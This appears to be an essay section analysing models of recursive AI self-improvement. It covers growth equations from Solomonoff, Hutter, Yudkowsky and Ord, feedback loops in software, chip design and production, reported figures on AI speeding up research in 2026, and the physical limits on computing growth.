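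Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as one brain cost $10 million in 1985. By 2025 it would cost about $10,000, and 10,000 such machines, roughly enough to match the field, would cost $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year, R would be 0.1. By his equations, c would take nearly ten years to reach 10, another year to reach 100, and six more weeks to become infinite. If research stayed at its human pace, the same spending would raise c only to about 4 in those roughly 11 years.

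He thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely. He did not expect anything to become infinite because, he wrote, infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid.

His price forecast was good. $10,000 in 1985 is about $30,000 in today's money, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of 10^15 FLOP/s at about $15,000. Spending has far exceeded what he imagined. The $60 billion that buyers spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 would pay for four million such machines, 400 times as many as he thought would match the field. By his second equation, computing power per dollar should now be improving hundreds of times as fast as in 1985, but it is improving only about twice as fast. Evidently a machine with a brain's computing power can't necessarily do a computer scientist's work, and research may not speed up in proportion to the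 number of researchers.

Hutter quotes a shorter version of the argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which concerns the researchers' speed instead of their number. If AI systems do the research, then "computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work". The first doubling takes two years. After it the researchers run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the two years after that take six months. The total is

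2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Hutter remarks that Moore's law would then predict its own breakdown, through acceleration and not through the slowdown that people usually expect.

Growth has accelerated before. Hutter cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it began, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. In Hanson's account, growth settled at a new steady pace after each jump, whereas Yudkowsky's doubling times keep getting shorter.

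### Better computers or more of them

Hutter distinguishes two kinds of computing explosion. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers until it becomes "computronium", the best computer that physics allows. In an outward explosion, computers stay equally good, but more and more matter turns into computers until no accessible matter is left. Heat and quantum mechanics end the inward explosion, while the speed of light and the expansion of the universe end the outward one.

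Both kinds of growth are happening now. Most of the recent growth in AI computing has been outward, since about three quarters of it came from buying more chips.

Bystanders to an inward explosion would soon be unable to follow what the machines were doing, but they could keep their distance. In an outward explosion, they would have to compete with the machines for matter and energy.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

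Many recent models of self-improving AI use one equation, which Ord takes as his starting point:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of the technology and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how strongly a higher level speeds up further progress. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which gives three cases:

| Exponent | Each doubling | 20 doublings, if the first takes 2 years | Type of growth |
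| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r below 1 (here 0.5) | takes 41% longer than the last | 4,900 years | slower than exponential |
| r equal to 1 | takes the same time | 40 years | exponential |
| r above 1 (here 2) | takes half as long as the last | just under 4 years | infinite at a finite date |

Yudkowsky's series is the case r = 2, and Solomonoff's equations approach that case as c gets large. A constant doubling time requires r to be exactly 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge.

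Even slight acceleration makes a large difference to distant limits. Suppose that the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, which corresponds to r = 1.15. The doublings take 2 years, 1.8 years, 1.62 years and so on, and the whole endless series adds up to

2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 years

Any finite limit, however high, would therefore be reached in less than 20 years. The table compares this with growth at a constant doubling time. Growth by a factor of 10^11 corresponds to Forethought's estimate of how much computing could still grow on Earth, and 10^20 to its estimate for computing with the Sun's energy. A factor of 10^40 corresponds to the difference between a laptop from 2000 and Lloyd's ultimate laptop.

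| Total growth | 2 years per doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter | Length of the last doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^3 | 20 years | 13 years | 9 months |
| 10^6 | 40 years | 17.6 years | 3 months |
| 10^11 | 73 years | 19.6 years | 16 days |
| 10^20 | 133 years | 19.98 years | 19 hours |
| 10^40 | 266 years | 20 years, less 9 minutes | 1 minute |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. If each were only 1% shorter, the infinite series of doublings would add up to 200 years, and growth of 10^11 would take 62 years, compared with 73 at a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, the same growth would take about 630 years.

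Whether r is above 1 depends on whether the research labour added by better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The best data is on AI software research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an estimate that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of software progress, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If AI labour grows in proportion to software progress, each doubling would take 11% less time than the last at the central estimate, close to the example above. But it would take nearly three times as long at the low end, and 39% less time at the high end. Forethought puts the chance that software progress would accelerate on its own at about 50%.

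Solomonoff's paper suggests, in an afterthought, a reason for a higher figure. Human scientists can share only what they can put into words, while the parts of one large machine could exchange all the information they hold. He therefore expected a machine n times as large to be much more than n times as productive.

### The time around the loop

Progress comes in steps, although the equation treats it as continuous. Engineers design a chip, a factory makes it, and only then can AI run on it and help design the next one. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, because it takes that long to cross the gap.

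If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so A never becomes infinite, even if every cycle adds vastly more than the last. A can become infinite by a certain date only if the cycles shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit in before it. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would all fit into two years, and A would then become infinite even if each cycle added the same fixed amount. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

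Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. For example, the last doubling in the table above would take one minute, which is too short to run the necessary experiments, train a model or make a chip.

Growth can still accelerate a great deal with a minimum generation time. If each cycle doubles A, and cycles shrink by 10% each time until they reach three months, growth by a factor of 10^11 would take 22 years, compared with 19.6 years without the minimum and 73 years with a constant doubling time. Growth by a factor of 10^40 would take 46 years, compared with 20 years without the minimum and 266 years with a constant doubling time. Ord's argument rules out infinite growth, but fast finite growth is enough to reach the physical limits early.

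Ord expects such growth to go through four phases. At first people do the research, and growth is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over, the cycles get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the cycles cannot get shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally it levels off near a ceiling, as on a logistic curve.

People living through the second phase could not tell from the data how it would end. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, it would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is faster than exponential but always finite, though many analysts seeing those three months of data would conclude that the measure was heading for infinity.

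Progress can also become very fast while remaining exponential. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate, and 73 years of doublings would take a little over seven years.

### Software, chip design and chip production

The generation time depends on what AI is improving. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops and gives very rough odds that each would accelerate on its own once AI did all the work in it:

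| What AI improves | What has to happen before the gain feeds back | Delay | Chance of acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Developers train a new model | about 3 months | 50% |
| Chip design | Factories adopt the technology and make new chips | many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Builders complete new factories | years | 80% |

The slowest loop, in which robots build chip factories and more robots, is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. If robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots makes growth faster than exponential. The odds for chip design are based on the historical record, in which each doubling of research effort produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration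 at 75% for software and chip design together and 90% for all three loops. These odds don't account for regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

AI will probably automate software research first, because all of the work happens on computers. Better software lets the same hardware do more, perhaps 12 orders of magnitude more by Forethought's estimate, but it doesn't add memory or raw speed. It can help hardware reach its physical limits sooner only by helping to design chips and factories.

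Some cycles are much shorter than three months. In seconds, an AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions. Ord expects gains from such short cycles to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. At the other extreme, replacing the light source and optics that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

Forethought suggests that effective training compute could double as fast as every day or so, compared with about every three months recently. This is hard to reconcile with the delays in the table. If developers still needed three months to train a model, each new model would have to use 90 doublings more effective compute than the last, or 27 orders of magnitude, which is more than twice the improvement Forethought thinks is possible in software. Forethought expects AI to shorten the delays, but for doubling to be that fast, they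 would have to shrink to days or hours.

### How much AI speeds up research now

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied a lot with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

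*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, September 2026) reported that agents at OpenAI did three days' work for every day of human research. That does not make research four times as fast, because agents may do work that people would otherwise have skipped, and people remain the bottleneck elsewhere. Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on gains from parallel chips, applies here too. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.85 times as fast. If agents did 79%, it would go 4.8 times as fast.

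The futurist Ramez Naam uses the same data to argue against forecasts of rapid self-improvement. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. The task lengths estimated by extrapolating METR's time horizons from models' scores on other tests are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

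If real work followed METR's trend of tenfold growth a year, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of only 18 months. More importantly, Naam found that the gap has been widening, since task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and the success rate doubled between March and October, which does not suggest stagnation. But the internal figures are the better guide to how much AI speeds up research, because they come from research. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would show only that a model no longer makes mistakes on that kind of task.

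AI has also begun to improve the chips it runs on. OpenAI used its models to optimise circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that Jalapeño took half as long to develop as a typical chip. OpenAI's models also improved the design of AMD's next flagship graphics chip by 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area, according to Ferreira (2026) in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. Ferreira adds that a year's worth of chip development took less than five months.

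A 14% gain is about a fifth of a doubling, or roughly four months of ordinary progress in performance per dollar. The time saved in design could matter more, because it shortens the cycle and AI can save it again on the next chip. But faster design doesn't shorten production. If each takes 12 months, cutting design to five months shortens the whole cycle from 24 months to 17, and even instant design would shorten it only to 12.

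### Whether physical production would hold growth back

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) splits the case for a sudden transformation of the world into two claims. The first is that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated all AI research. Epoch AI finds this quite plausible because the known bottlenecks do not clearly seem strong enough to prevent it. The second is that a huge number of such AI systems could develop and build almost anything within a few years. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, for example, thinks that within a year or two they might develop spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI objects that hardly anyone has worked out how hard such technologies are to build.

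People who expect fast physical growth often argue that fruit fly populations can double in days, so physical things can copy themselves that fast. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence about machines and prefers detailed engineering studies that state their assumptions about what AI can do. It found only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and calculated that the system could double in size within weeks.

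Data from existing industry suggests slower growth. In 2022 American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added about $2.6 trillion of value. If they had produced nothing but more buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. The next table shows how long the 3,000-fold increase in energy supply that Forethought assumed for Earth would take at each of these growth rates.

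| Basis | Doubling time | Time for a 3,000-fold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World electricity supply today | 23 years | 270 years |
| Today's factories, if they built only more factories | 2 years | 23 years |
| Binder's design, taking "weeks" as four | 4 weeks | 11 months |

The disagreement over physical production therefore affects the date far more than uncertainty about how much energy the Earth can supply. The slowest rate is too pessimistic if robots can do most of the building, because electricity supply now grows slowly partly for lack of demand. The fastest rate is still only theoretical. Until someone builds factories that mostly build themselves, the middle row is the safest of the three for a world with abundant AI labour. Even that row assumes that people want to devote all of industry to growth.

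AI developers may not want AI to speed up its own progress. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes the industry slows down. Pachocki has also called for mandatory safety rules. In 2012, Hutter thought unwillingness was the most likely thing to prevent runaway growth, although he did not think it very likely to do so.

### Earlier limits at the same height

Faster progress brings computing to its physical limits sooner but does not raise them. The Landauer limit is the same whether a person or an AI designed the chip, and the Earth receives no more sunlight when computing grows faster. AI might get around a limit that applies only to one technology, for instance by making reversible computing practical, but the quantum limits and the speed of light apply to every machine.

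Faster growth can even reach the limit set by the speed of light at a smaller size. In the next 20 years, machines that leave the solar system now can reach at most the matter within 20 light-years. At the density of matter near the Sun, that is about 100 solar masses, which allows fewer than seven doublings beyond the solar system. In 200 years they could reach about 100,000 solar masses. A civilisation that fitted all its doublings into 20 years would therefore use up everything within reach and then slow to the cubic growth of an expanding sphere. This corresponds to r = 2/3 in the growth equation, a value that research cannot raise.
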